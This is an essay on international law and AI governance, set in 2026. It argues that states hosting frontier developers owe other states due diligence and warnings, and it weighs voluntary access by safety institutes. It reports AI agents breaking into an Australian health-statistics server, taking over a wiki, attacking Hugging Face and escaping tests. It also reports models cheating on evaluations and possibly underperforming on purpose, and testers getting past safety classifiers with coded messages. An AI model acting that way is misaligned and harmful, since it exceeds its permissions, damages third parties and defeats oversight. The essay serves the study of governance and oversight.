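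A host state also knows, or could find out, about dangers that other countries can't see. Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet accepts that developers have the clearest view of what their models can do and how they behave. The American government has no general right to see a developer's records, but Congress could pass a law creating one. Australia's parliament could pass the same law, but a company with little business in Australia could ignore it with few consequences.

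A host state gains more than most countries from taking the risk of frontier development. It collects taxes from developers and their staff, and its armed forces and intelligence agencies may get the best models first. If people in other countries share the risk but not these gains, they can fairly demand that the host limit the risk.

Finally, much of the harm may fall abroad. The United States has about 4% of the world's people. If an AI catastrophe hit every country equally hard, about 96% of the victims would live elsewhere, and few of them could vote in American elections. A government that counted only the harm to its own people would accept far too much risk.

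Control matters most of the four. A small country might collect most of a developer's tax through an accounting arrangement while all the staff and computers are elsewhere. It may owe money to the victims of an accident, but it can't have a duty to stop a dangerous training run, because it has no way to stop one. Another country might host a developer but earn nothing from it, with the owners and customers all living abroad. If that host could prevent a disaster with a single order, it would still be wrong to do nothing.

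A host government can't fairly claim it didn't know about a danger if it could have demanded the developer's records, had good reason to think they would reveal the danger, and decided not to look.

### From smelter smoke to climate change

In 1941, an arbitral tribunal set out a similar rule for air pollution. A private smelter at Trail, British Columbia, had released sulphur dioxide in the 1920s and 1930s that drifted south and damaged crops and trees in Washington State, and the United States and Canada took the dispute to arbitration. The tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if clear and convincing evidence establishes the injury. It also required the smelter to monitor the weather and limit its emissions. Canada had agreed beforehand to accept responsibility for the damage, so the case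 is weaker authority on whether a state is responsible for harm caused by a private company.

In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and hadn't warned the ships. The court ruled that a state may not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states.

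The Court added that control of territory doesn't prove knowledge by itself. But it let Britain rely on inference, since a victim can rarely collect evidence inside another state. A country attacked by an AI agent would be in a similar position, because the developer would hold the logs.

In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the duty to prevent harm across borders in 19 draft articles. They apply to lawful activities that risk causing significant harm in another state, including those with a small chance of causing a disaster. The state hosting the activity must take "all appropriate measures" to prevent the harm or at least reduce the risk. States have never turned the articles into a treaty, but lawyers often use them as a guide to customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they consider them binding.

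In July 2025 the International Court of Justice applied the customary duty to greenhouse gas emissions in an advisory opinion, which is authoritative but not binding. The judges found unanimously that states must use all means at their disposal to keep activities under their jurisdiction or control from significantly harming the climate. A state can break this duty by failing to regulate private companies, and the Court treated that as the state's own failure, so nobody has to show that the companies acted for the government. If the same reasoning applied to AI, the United States could be at fault for failing to supervise OpenAI even if it had no part in OpenAI's decisions.

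### Reasonable steps

All this law relies on due diligence, a duty to take reasonable steps to prevent serious harm to other states. It is a duty of conduct, so a state that takes those steps hasn't broken it even if harm follows. The steps have to match the danger and the state's means, and they have to change with experience. In early 2026, few officials may have expected AI agents to break out of tests, but after that summer no host state could call such an accident unforeseeable.

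In a 2010 case about a pulp mill on the river between Argentina and Uruguay, the International Court of Justice said that states must adopt rules and be vigilant in enforcing them against private operators. The 2001 articles divide the work into stages, which the table compares with the federal position in the United States, the main host of frontier developers.

| Stage in the 2001 articles | What a host might do about AI | US federal position, early December 2026 |
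|---|---|---|
| Authorisation (Article 6) | Approve the most dangerous development or use in advance | The June order disclaims licensing, though officials can use export controls |
| Risk assessment (Article 7) | Examine possible harm abroad before approving | CAISSI tests models by agreement |
| Monitoring (Article 5) | Inspect developers regularly | No general power to inspect |
| Notice of a risk (Article 8) | Inform states likely to suffer, and normally wait for their reply before approving | No general duty in statute |
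| Notice of an emergency (Article 17) | Tell those states without delay, by the fastest means available | An early-warning system for companies is planned |

A host that followed every stage would have to license some AI development, but a host could carry out the last two stages without licensing anything. Article 14 also lets a state withhold information vital to its national security or to protecting industrial secrets, though it must share as much as it can in good faith. A government could therefore warn others that a type of agent had learned to escape its tests, without revealing how the developer had built it.

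### Rockets and reactors

States have accepted stricter duties over private companies' activities in space. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, a state must authorise and continually supervise its companies' space activities, and is responsible for them as well as for its own. A 1972 convention makes the launching state pay for damage on the ground even if it took every reasonable precaution. Canada relied partly on that convention to claim about C$6 million after a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over its north in 1978. The Soviet Union eventually paid half.

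A similar rule for AI would give a host state a strong reason to supervise its developers, because the state would pay for their accidents even if it had not been careless. But while people can usually trace a rocket to its launch site, it may be much harder to prove which model wrote a piece of malicious software, or how much the model helped the person who used it. States also agreed to the space rules when governments launched nearly everything. A host with several private developers to answer for would be less willing to sign.

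The treaty on nuclear accidents is easier to copy. After the reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation before the Soviet government announced anything. Five months later, states adopted a convention on early notification. If an accident may send a significant amount of radiation across a border, the state where it happened must immediately notify the countries that could be affected and tell them when and exactly where it happened. The duty also covers accidents at private companies under the state's jurisdiction.

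A duty to notify other states would be a small burden, since a host can give notice without licensing developers or publishing their secrets. Notice might matter even more for AI than for nuclear accidents, because Sweden could measure the radiation from Chernobyl, but an AI agent may leave few traces that its victim can interpret.

### Does the law cover AI?

No court has applied these rules to a frontier developer. The closest legal debate is about cyberattacks, where the case for a binding duty is weak. Kenny (2023) argues that due diligence comes from specific rules, such as those on the environment, and doesn't extend automatically to every activity. He notes that states at the United Nations have described it as a voluntary norm in cyberspace, and finds too little state practice to make it binding.

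Governments disagree about whether states have a due diligence obligation for cyber operations. In statements collected by the UN in 2021, Japan said they do. The United States and Britain said there wasn't enough state practice to establish one. Both host leading developers, so they had more to lose from a binding duty than most countries. Their view still counts in law, because customary rules depend on what states do and accept as binding.

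The 2001 articles are also limited to harm from an activity's "physical consequences". An AI system that helped somebody release a virus or caused an explosion at a chemical plant might meet that test, but one that only copied files probably wouldn't. Buchan treats malicious cyber conduct by private groups as a form of transboundary harm, but still thinks new treaties on specific threats will be crucial.

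Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, instead derive a legal duty from the precautionary principle and the human right to life. The precautionary principle, which they treat as a general principle of international law, holds that states shouldn't put off preventive measures against serious or irreversible harm because the science is uncertain. They conclude that states are already obliged to regulate AI development, because experts can't rule out that AI will cause human extinction.

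This would help with loss of control, whose probability nobody can reliably estimate. But Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that the principle's exact legal meaning remains in dispute. Human rights law also protects people abroad less clearly than people at home. In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee said that states must consider how activities on their territory could foreseeably affect the lives of people elsewhere. The European Court of Human Rights took a narrower view in 2024, when it refused to let young people in Portugal bring a climate case against 32 other countries. And a duty that falls on every state doesn't show that hosts owe more, although hosts would have to do more to meet it.

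If a host state fails in its duties, victims may still receive no compensation. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, observes that research on responsible AI has focused on preventing harm and much less on compensating for it, especially when the damage crosses borders. Tran outlines a global system for compensation and accountability but expects rivalry between the major powers to hinder it.

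States have also made political promises. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the US and China, affirmed that developers of the most powerful frontier systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for their safety. The declaration calls for governments to cooperate because many of the risks are international, but it gives no special duty to the states that host the developers.

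The legal case for a host state's duty is therefore strongest where AI could cause a physical disaster abroad and the host has had warning of it. For ordinary cyber intrusions, the case for a duty is mainly moral. How much a host should do also depends on who else could have prevented the harm, and the answer differs between misuse, accidents and loss of control.

### Misuse by a foreign user

Suppose a man in one country uses an American chatbot to write malicious software, then uses the software to attack a hospital in another country. The developer has his conversations and perhaps his payment details. The American government learns of the conversations only if the company reports them or an agency is already watching him. His own government may know much more about who he is and what he has done before.

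Suppose a man in one country uses a US developer's model to attack a hospital's computer systems in another. Several governments could respond. The US government could make the developer close his account or improve its safeguards for all users. His own police could arrest him, and the hospital's government could help it repair its systems. As the host state, the United States should require reasonable safeguards and pass on warnings quickly. It has no good way of judging every user in the world, and the man's own government has a stronger duty to deal with him.

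A host state can also restrict access too much. An order like the one that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026 would stop an attacker from using a model against a hospital, but it would also take the model away from the people defending the hospital.

### The Australian intrusion

The Australian case was an accident. In June 2026 OpenAI had an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, research public spending on health. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June in eastern Australia (18 June in the United States), it turned to a website with statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament, reports that the agent broke into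 the site and retrieved both public and non-public data.

The agent had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. According to OpenAI's later email, the agent read parts of the server's program files and settings, listed other files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or passwords, deleted anything, or kept a way to get back in.

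The site held aggregate data on health spending and drug subsidies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026), and the government said the agent had accessed no personal information. Some coverage made the breach sound worse. The standfirst of Hall's *OpenAI’s agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere* refers to government health care records. The damage was small, but the same method might have done much more harm on a server with medical records.

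OpenAI had recorded the intrusion internally by 12 August, after searching back through billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address used for security tips from the public. Nobody there noticed the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the intrusion nine days after the email arrived.

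News of the intrusion therefore took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI apparently didn't know what its agent had done. At least 29 more passed between its internal record and the email, and Australian officials then took nine days to pass the warning on to the prime minister's office. A rule requiring companies to report within a day of discovery would have cut the delay by about a month. To avoid the rest, OpenAI would have needed to watch its agents more closely in June, and Australian officials would have needed a better way of handling warnings.

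PM&C calls the timing and method of OpenAI's first notice inadequate. It also says that Australia's procedures work well for malicious attacks but weren't designed to recognise something this new.

The US government's role is less clear. Australia's first known warning came from OpenAI, and there is no public sign that the US government knew earlier. California's reporting law probably didn't apply, because nobody was hurt. Foreign governments might reasonably blame the US more for having no rule under which it would have been told about the intrusion than for the intrusion itself, which few people had foreseen in June.

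Australia also found it hard to question the company. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to send executives to a Senate hearing on 1 October, citing short notice, and the hearing was later cancelled. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that both appeared before another committee five days later. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised there and accepted that the company should have told government officials directly. OpenAI now reports data security incidents immediately.

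Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, promised legal consequences and said an inquiry would consider whether prosecutors could charge OpenAI with a crime. In November he announced plans for an AI safety regulator, according to The Queenslander's *AI safety watchdog to be set up after Medicare breach* (2026). The government accepted all 18 recommendations from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, but the department only asked officials to consider compulsory reporting, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). Companies have no new duty yet, but ministers want to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

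Other victims have had to rely on journalists. A swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki earlier in 2026, and Fortune (2026) reports that the company confirmed it only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. The company conceded in Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* that it needed to disclose more, and said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. A host state could write that standard and require every developer on its territory to follow it.

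The United States would also have a selfish reason to warn the affected government. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist whom Hall interviewed, thought Australia and OpenAI should be able to settle the matter because Australia wants the company there. But a hostile government that found an American AI agent in its health ministry might think it was spying. A prompt warning from Washington, with details that officials could check, would make that mistake less likely.

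### Loss of control inside the company

Suppose a developer uses an unreleased model to design the next one, and the model begins to act against its instructions in ways the staff can't reliably correct. Other states have no foreign user to arrest, and threatening to ban the model's sale does little because it isn't on any market. Only the company's staff can see the problem, and the host is the only government that can force them to stop.

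Other countries can't easily protect themselves in this case either. Australia could have repaired its website before the agent arrived, but it can't repair a fault in a model it doesn't know about. If the model copies itself abroad before anybody gives a warning, there may be little time left to act. The host's duty is strongest in this case because every other country depends on it alone, whereas several states could have helped in the other two.

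Parts of this hypothetical situation have already happened. An unreleased research prototype led the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, according to Fortune (2026), and the agents involved lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. They behaved worst when they had a great deal of time and computing power for a task that might be impossible. An inspector could check for those conditions before a test starts.

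Due diligence includes finding out about a danger when there is good reason to suspect one, so a host may have to investigate even if it knows no more than anybody else. OpenAI wrote in June that policymakers had limited insight into how far AI was speeding up its own development. Under the Corfu Channel judgment, control of territory doesn't prove knowledge, so a disaster that nobody in government had foreseen might not break the law. But developers and AISI have now warned governments about this risk in writing, and the host is the only state that can make the company answer.

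The host state may also be the least willing to ask its developers for information. A lead in automated AI research could bring military and economic power, and a host that slowed its own developers would worry about rivals catching up. People in other countries would share the danger but get little of the power. The host's self-interest may therefore not be enough to make it ask, which is why the premises about benefit and harm abroad matter most here.

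### Several hosts, open weights and other objections

A frontier developer rarely operates in only one country. It may have its headquarters in California, research staff in London and data centres in several other states, so it can be hard to say which state is the host. Space law deals with a similar problem by allowing a launch to have more than one launching state. The Beijing-based World Internet Conference convened Chinese and foreign experts to propose a more flexible rule. Its *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends dividing responsibilities according to each party's actual control, access to information and ability to respond.

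On that basis, a state that hosts only a data centre should be ready to shut it down and to tell others about an accident there. Britain should supervise the research that Google DeepMind does in London, and the US should supervise the decisions that its parent company makes in California. When two states share duties, each may leave the work to the other, so the two governments would have to agree in advance on who inspects what.

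A host state loses most of its control over a model once the developer publishes the weights. It can act before publication, and it has more reason to be careful then because publication is irreversible. Afterwards, it can mainly warn others about what the model can do. States where people download and run the model take on more of the responsibility.

Developers might also leave a state that imposes strict duties. Shipowners have for decades avoided strict rules by registering their vessels in countries with light ones. Other states responded by inspecting foreign ships in their own ports and detaining unsafe ones. Large markets such as the EU can treat released models in much the same way, so a developer would gain less by moving. But they can't do this with a model that a company uses only internally. To guard against loss of control, the main hosts would need to agree on minimum rules.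 Until they do, the fear of losing developers is a fair reason for a host to start with light duties, such as incident reports, but a poor reason to impose none.

A powerful host could also use its duties as an excuse for dominance. OpenAI wants the US to tighten export controls and keep its lead in computing power, and calls this "a frontier safety strategy". That may be true if American rules are safer, but the policy would also suit an American company whose rivals need the same chips. Since the host owes its duty to people abroad, one way to test such a policy is to ask how it benefits them. A warning or a shared test result makes them safer. An export ban might too, if it keeps a dangerous tool from criminals, but the host should have to explain how.

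Every state must also protect its own people. A human hacker could presumably have used the same flaw in the Medicare website, and a duty on the United States would not have fixed it. PM&C tells Australian agencies to replace old technology and connect fewer systems to the internet. For attacks and accidents, this supports having the host supervise the developer while other states secure their own networks. It does not reduce the host's duty over loss of control, because other states can do little to protect themselves from it.

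### What the host's institute should do

The duty belongs to the state, and an institute that can't give companies orders can carry out only part of it. The institute's most important task would be to find out what happens inside companies, because other countries depend on the host most for this information. OpenAI proposes that independent assessors, certified by the American institute, should periodically examine each company's internal deployments, model weight security and monitoring, and report their findings to the institute. This would be a good way for a host to meet its duties, especially if the assessors could also visit at short notice.

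Someone also has to warn other countries, and the institute has the technical staff to write a useful warning. It could follow the nuclear convention's approach and report what the agent did, when it did it, which systems it affected and how to fix the vulnerability. None of this requires disclosing the model's weights or the developer's methods. The warning should go to a contact in each government who can be reached at any hour, with a copy to that country's institute.

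The World Internet Conference looked at 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% (at most seven) had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Host states can't fix that alone, but they could agree on a common reporting form and practise using it.

American law would probably have to change before CAISI took on a duty to warn foreign governments. Its mandate includes guarding American companies against foreign regulation, so its staff might hesitate to send evidence to a foreign government that could use it to fine an American developer. Congress could address this by giving CAISI an explicit duty to warn and specifying what its warnings may leave out.

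An institute must meet the same standard. OpenAI lists a test by Britain's AISI among the outside evaluations in which its models went beyond their intended limits. When a model does this on British government systems, Britain is the state where any harm originates. AISI should have to tell the affected people and governments as quickly as it would want a developer to.

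## Can access that rests on consent be relied on?

An institute can warn other countries only about dangers it knows of. AISI and its American counterpart rely on developers to show them unreleased models voluntarily, and developers haven't always done so.

### Promises and early refusals

Sunak announced the first promise in June 2023, saying that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI would give British researchers early access to new models, as Morrison reported in *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week*. At Bletchley that November, leading companies committed to government testing. Neither side published detailed terms, so it is hard to say whether the companies had promised to hand over every important model or only to work out how such tests might run.

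In 2024 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, relayed a Politico report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had failed to share their models with the British institute before release. Only Google DeepMind had done so. Anthropic said it was still discussing with the institute how government testing could work. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Politico that companies couldn't jump through hoops in every country and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. His answer suggested that a developer forced to choose would put its own government first.

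In August 2024 the American institute signed memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic that set out how it would receive "major new models" before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The memoranda were not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. That autumn the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, said that all the leading developers had committed to work with it on tests, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) from CSIS, a Washington think tank. But the government didn't announce testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI until May 2026, 20 months after the first two agreements.

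### What the signatories promise

The May 2026 agreements let CAISI test models before and after release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, that experts from other agencies may take part, and that some testing can happen in classified environments. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

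NIST's announcement gives no minimum time for testing, no definition of the models covered and no notice period for ending an agreement. The terms can also change when the government changes. NIST says officials renegotiated the earlier partnerships to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives and the administration's AI plan. A spokesperson told Axios that the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships continued under updated memoranda (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*).

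Britain has published the full text of three memoranda, all of them voluntary and not legally binding. They differ in how much each company offers AISI:

| Company and date | What the company offers AISI | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2025 | Continued joint research on capabilities and security risks | Whether AISI gets any model at all |
| OpenAI, July 2025 | Cooperation that "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information | Whether the programme ever starts; access to models before release |
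| Google DeepMind, December 2025 | "Priority technical access" to frontier models, and information on signs of accelerating AI progress | What "priority" means; whether access comes before release |

Anthropic could comply with the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) without sending AISI any unreleased models. The government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) gives OpenAI nearly as much freedom by using the word "may". AISI's own access agreements with developers could well be more specific, but the public hasn't seen their terms and so can't hold companies to them.

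Google DeepMind made the firmest promise, in the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), which runs for 36 months, until about December 2028. Two details weaken Britain's position. The signatory is Google LLC of Mountain View, California, so the American government has influence over this promise too. The two sides also agreed that taking part would neither help nor harm Google in competing for government contracts. That is a sensible precaution against a company using access to its models to win favour, but it means that Britain can't easily use contracts to reward access or punish its withdrawal.

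### How companies kept their White House commitments

The best systematic evidence on whether companies keep such promises concerns the eight commitments they made to the White House from July 2023 onwards. One was to share information with governments and other companies about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on what each had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on about 76% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

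Four of the indicators concern sharing information. All 16 companies had joined a forum for sharing it, because all belonged to a consortium run by the American institute. Nine (56.3%) shared information with other companies, and seven (43.8%) belonged to a forum that passed on information about risks. Only two companies (12.5%), OpenAI and Anthropic, got the point for sharing non-public information with a government.

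The 12.5% could be too low. Companies hadn't promised to publish what they told governments, so a company that shared information privately would have scored zero. Google got no point, although Google DeepMind had reportedly been the only company to give AISI early access. The figure could also overstate the access given by the two companies that passed, since Wang and colleagues gave them the point for signing memoranda that permit testing, regardless of what testing followed. It is certainly out of date, because Google and Microsoft would presumably also pass after the agreements of May 2026, which would bring the share to at least 25%.

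### The dispute of autumn 2026

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cyber security and the life sciences with relaxed safeguards, to approved users only. According to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, the Financial Times reported that American organisations had tested the model before release but that Anthropic had declined to submit it to AISI. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, calls this the first time Anthropic has bypassed AISI. Given the reports from 2024, that can be true only of the period since Anthropic began sharing its models.

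In its launch announcement, Anthropic limited the model to "a set of US organisations" and said it was working with the US government to give other partners, including foreign ones, access as quickly as possible. The announcement doesn't make clear who decided to leave AISI out, and neither does the Cabinet Office's reply that AISI continued to work closely with companies, "including Anthropic". Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that some people in Britain feared the US government would become the only one to review frontier models.

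AISI still had some access. In the week Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, AISI tested Astra, OpenAI's most advanced model. Jones reports that OpenAI rates Astra as "critical" for its cyber security capability.

Then, on 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior official told Politico that the administration wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. The official said the request was justified because the developers were American, and added that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". If so, either US agencies had finished testing Astra before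 AISI received it, or OpenAI didn't follow the policy.

Two days before Politico's story, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links the request to these models. AISI could still have tested the public versions, but with their safeguards on and too late to influence the launch.

The request ended as informally as it began. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed it, as Reuters recounted in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). In *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, Butcher (2026) adds that AISI regained access to unreleased models after Narayan lobbied privately. Butcher includes Google DeepMind among the companies affected, although the September reports named only OpenAI and Anthropic.

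Much of this story comes from unnamed officials:

| Claim | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| AISI had no access to Mythos 5.1 before release | Financial Times report; AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access |
| The White House asked both companies to hold models back | Politico, citing an administration official and another person; a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg |
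| AISI missed Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Press reports; neither company confirmed it |
| The White House withdrew the request | Telegraph report; Trump's representatives and both companies gave Reuters no immediate reply |
| Narayan's lobbying brought this about | Telegraph report, relayed by Butcher |

Even the length of the interruption is uncertain. Reports of the request and its reversal appeared 17 days apart. Butcher writes that the White House's order had prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. If that is right, officials must have acted by 1 September, and the interruption lasted at least 40 days.

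Nobody has reported a legal order behind the September request, and the companies may have agreed with the reasons for it. They also knew that the Commerce Department had barred foreigners from Anthropic's two best models in June. As written, that directive also covered AISI's staff. So AISI needs consent from the developer and, in practice, from the American government, which has not signed any promise to let AISI see models.

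### What institutes outside the host states can do

Britain did have agreements with the American government. The 2024 agreement covered joint tests and staff exchanges, and a later technology agreement, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*, committed the two institutes to improving their understanding of the most advanced models' capabilities. Neither prevented the September request. Such agreements give an institute useful methods and people to call when something goes wrong, which may have helped Narayan, but the host can suspend cooperation at any time.

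A country can also make an agreement with Britain, as Australia did in May 2026 while it was still setting up its own institute. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) lists sharing information on new capabilities and risks, and on the best ways to test AI systems. Such an agreement lets a country learn from experienced testers at little expense, but it is a poor source of information about a particular unreleased model, because AISI may have promised the developer confidentiality. If the US government or a developer cuts off AISI's access, Australia loses that source of information too.

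The International Network of AI Safety Institutes is the main multilateral option. Ten members launched it in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Under the Network's *Mission Statement* (2024), members would share research, develop common ways of testing models, agree on how to interpret the results, and help countries at all levels of development take part. They promised to share results from their national tests only "as appropriate", so no member has to share any.

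The Network's early joint exercises fit within these limits. In the first, American, British and Singaporean testers ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, to see why their results differed. Later exercises covered how models behave in different languages and how to test AI agents. This work makes it easier for one country to trust another's results. It doesn't require a developer to reveal an unreleased model, which is partly why ten governments could agree to it.

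In December 2025 the members, still including the US, adopted the Network's present name, which fits this technical work better than the old one. How much the US now contributes is less clear, because the priorities NIST set for its centre in March 2026 were mostly about American adoption, exports and rivals. CSIS argued that the US has a selfish reason to stay involved, because the practices the Network develops will mostly affect American companies. If the US left, the other members could still jointly test open models, but they would lose the member with the most influence over developers.

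Testing released models requires the least permission. Any institute can buy access to a public chatbot and try to get round its safeguards, though the developer could close its account. With an open-weight model such as Kimi K3, testers can also remove the safeguards and examine what the model can do without them, and nobody can take the model away. The American security review wouldn't delay such testing because it leaves out open models. But open models trail closed ones by several months, so an institute that relied on them would learn about the best models' capabilities well after their developers did.

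Finally, a government can make access a condition of selling in its country. The EU has a large enough market and the legal power to demand information from foreign developers. Most other countries are too small to do this alone, but several could adopt the same rule, such as refusing to buy a model for government use until one of their institutes had tested it. A developer could accept losing one such customer more easily than losing Japan, Canada, Britain and Australia together.

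This gives institutes more bargaining power than the other options, and a developer can't end it by withdrawing from a memorandum. It still wouldn't have helped with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was offering only to American organisations, because a country can't threaten to keep out a model that its developer isn't selling there. A country would also hurt its own hospitals and banks by keeping out a tool they needed for defence.

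### Has consent worked?

A supporter of voluntary access can point out that AISI tested its 30 models and CAISI completed its 40 evaluations under agreements with developers. The European Commission sent its first formal requests only in August 2026, and nobody has yet reported that it forced a developer to hand over an unreleased model for testing. Voluntary access has also grown. In early 2024 one leading company was reportedly sharing models before release, and by May 2026 five had agreements with the American centre. Even the autumn dispute ended within weeks, without a lawsuit or a new law.

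A sceptic would reply that the number of models an institute tests matters less than which ones it misses. An institute that tested 30 models and missed one would have a success rate of 97%, even if that one was the most dangerous. Mythos 5.1 was a model for cyber security and the life sciences with relaxed safeguards, just the kind AISI exists to examine. The reason for the September request makes this worse. If the White House holds models back because they might threaten American systems, foreign institutes will wait longest for the models that could do the most harm.

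The evidence doesn't fully support the sceptic either. By OpenAI's own rating, Astra was at least as worrying a cyber threat as Mythos 5.1, yet AISI tested Astra in the same week that it was refused access to Mythos 5.1. High stakes alone therefore don't explain the refusal, and the decisions of one company, or of officials dealing with it, must have mattered too. A British law wouldn't have solved the problem by itself, because it couldn't bind the White House and might not have covered a model reserved for American users.

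For now, consent seems reliable enough for an institute to build expertise and test most new models, but a government would be unwise to assume that it will see a particular dangerous model in time.

Better records could show whether that judgement is too harsh. AISI and CAISI publish how many tests they have run, but not how many they asked for. They could log every request, with the date the developer answered, the version it supplied, the safeguards it removed and any reason it gave for refusing. Much of this could stay confidential if a parliamentary committee could see it. If refusals and long delays were no more common for the most capable models than for the rest, the sceptic's case would be much weaker. Wang and colleagues suggest that, six months after making a commitment, companies report on what they have done, which would let outsiders check part of the log.

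Another test is possible in Europe, because OpenAI and Anthropic now answer to both AISI, which can only request information, and the Commission, which can fine them. If the companies' answers to the Commission's formal questions about the summer's incidents contain important facts that they had kept from AISI, that would be strong evidence that consent fails when a company has something to hide. If they had already told AISI most of what they told the Commission, the case for relying on consent would be stronger.

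The American government could also resolve some of the doubt about its own part by publishing the terms on which developers may share models with allies, including how long its review can take. If AISI then received the next model as dangerous as Mythos 5.1 on those terms, the autumn dispute would look more like a one-off problem caused by a new policy than a warning that access by consent is unreliable.

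## How much do institutes learn from the access they have?

An institute that gets a model on time may still learn little from it. A developer can give testers anything from an ordinary customer account to interviews with the developer's staff, and testers can answer different questions with each kind of access. How much they learn also depends on how many times they can run the model, because the worst behaviour may be rare.

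### From the public product to the company's files

With an ordinary account, testers can find out whether a member of the public could misuse a product today, but not what would happen if its safeguards failed.

Testing a version of a model with its safeguards off shows institutes how much damage a skilled attacker could do after stealing the model or getting round its filters, but the results can mislead. The AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, which can make a model look more capable than it is. It also found that agents solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power, so a low limit can make a model look weaker. A model might also do badly on purpose, and AISI has tested ten methods of detecting this.

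Developers can also give institutes access to their safeguards. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI gave AISI and its American counterpart non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests. The testers got past them using coded messages and other methods.

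To understand an accident, testers need to know what the model was trying to do. Many models write out their reasoning as they work. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests frontier models, found that models that cheated on tasks were aware that users wouldn't want them to. When a model needed written reasoning to exploit a clue, what it wrote almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to notice. But a model may not need to write anything before a simple bad action, and what it does write can be ambiguous. AISI had the records of its own July 2026 accident, but a week later it still couldn't be certain when the agent had understood that its actions were real.

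With the weights, testers can train a model further and see what changes. AISI studied this in biological models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering worked, but further training might undo it. This is useful to know about any model that might be stolen or published. Testers can also use the weights to examine a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes as it works, for signs that it has recognised a test or is hiding an ability. This could eventually be the best way to study loss of control, because it doesn't depend on what the model writes. It also requires the most from a developer, because the weights could be stolen.

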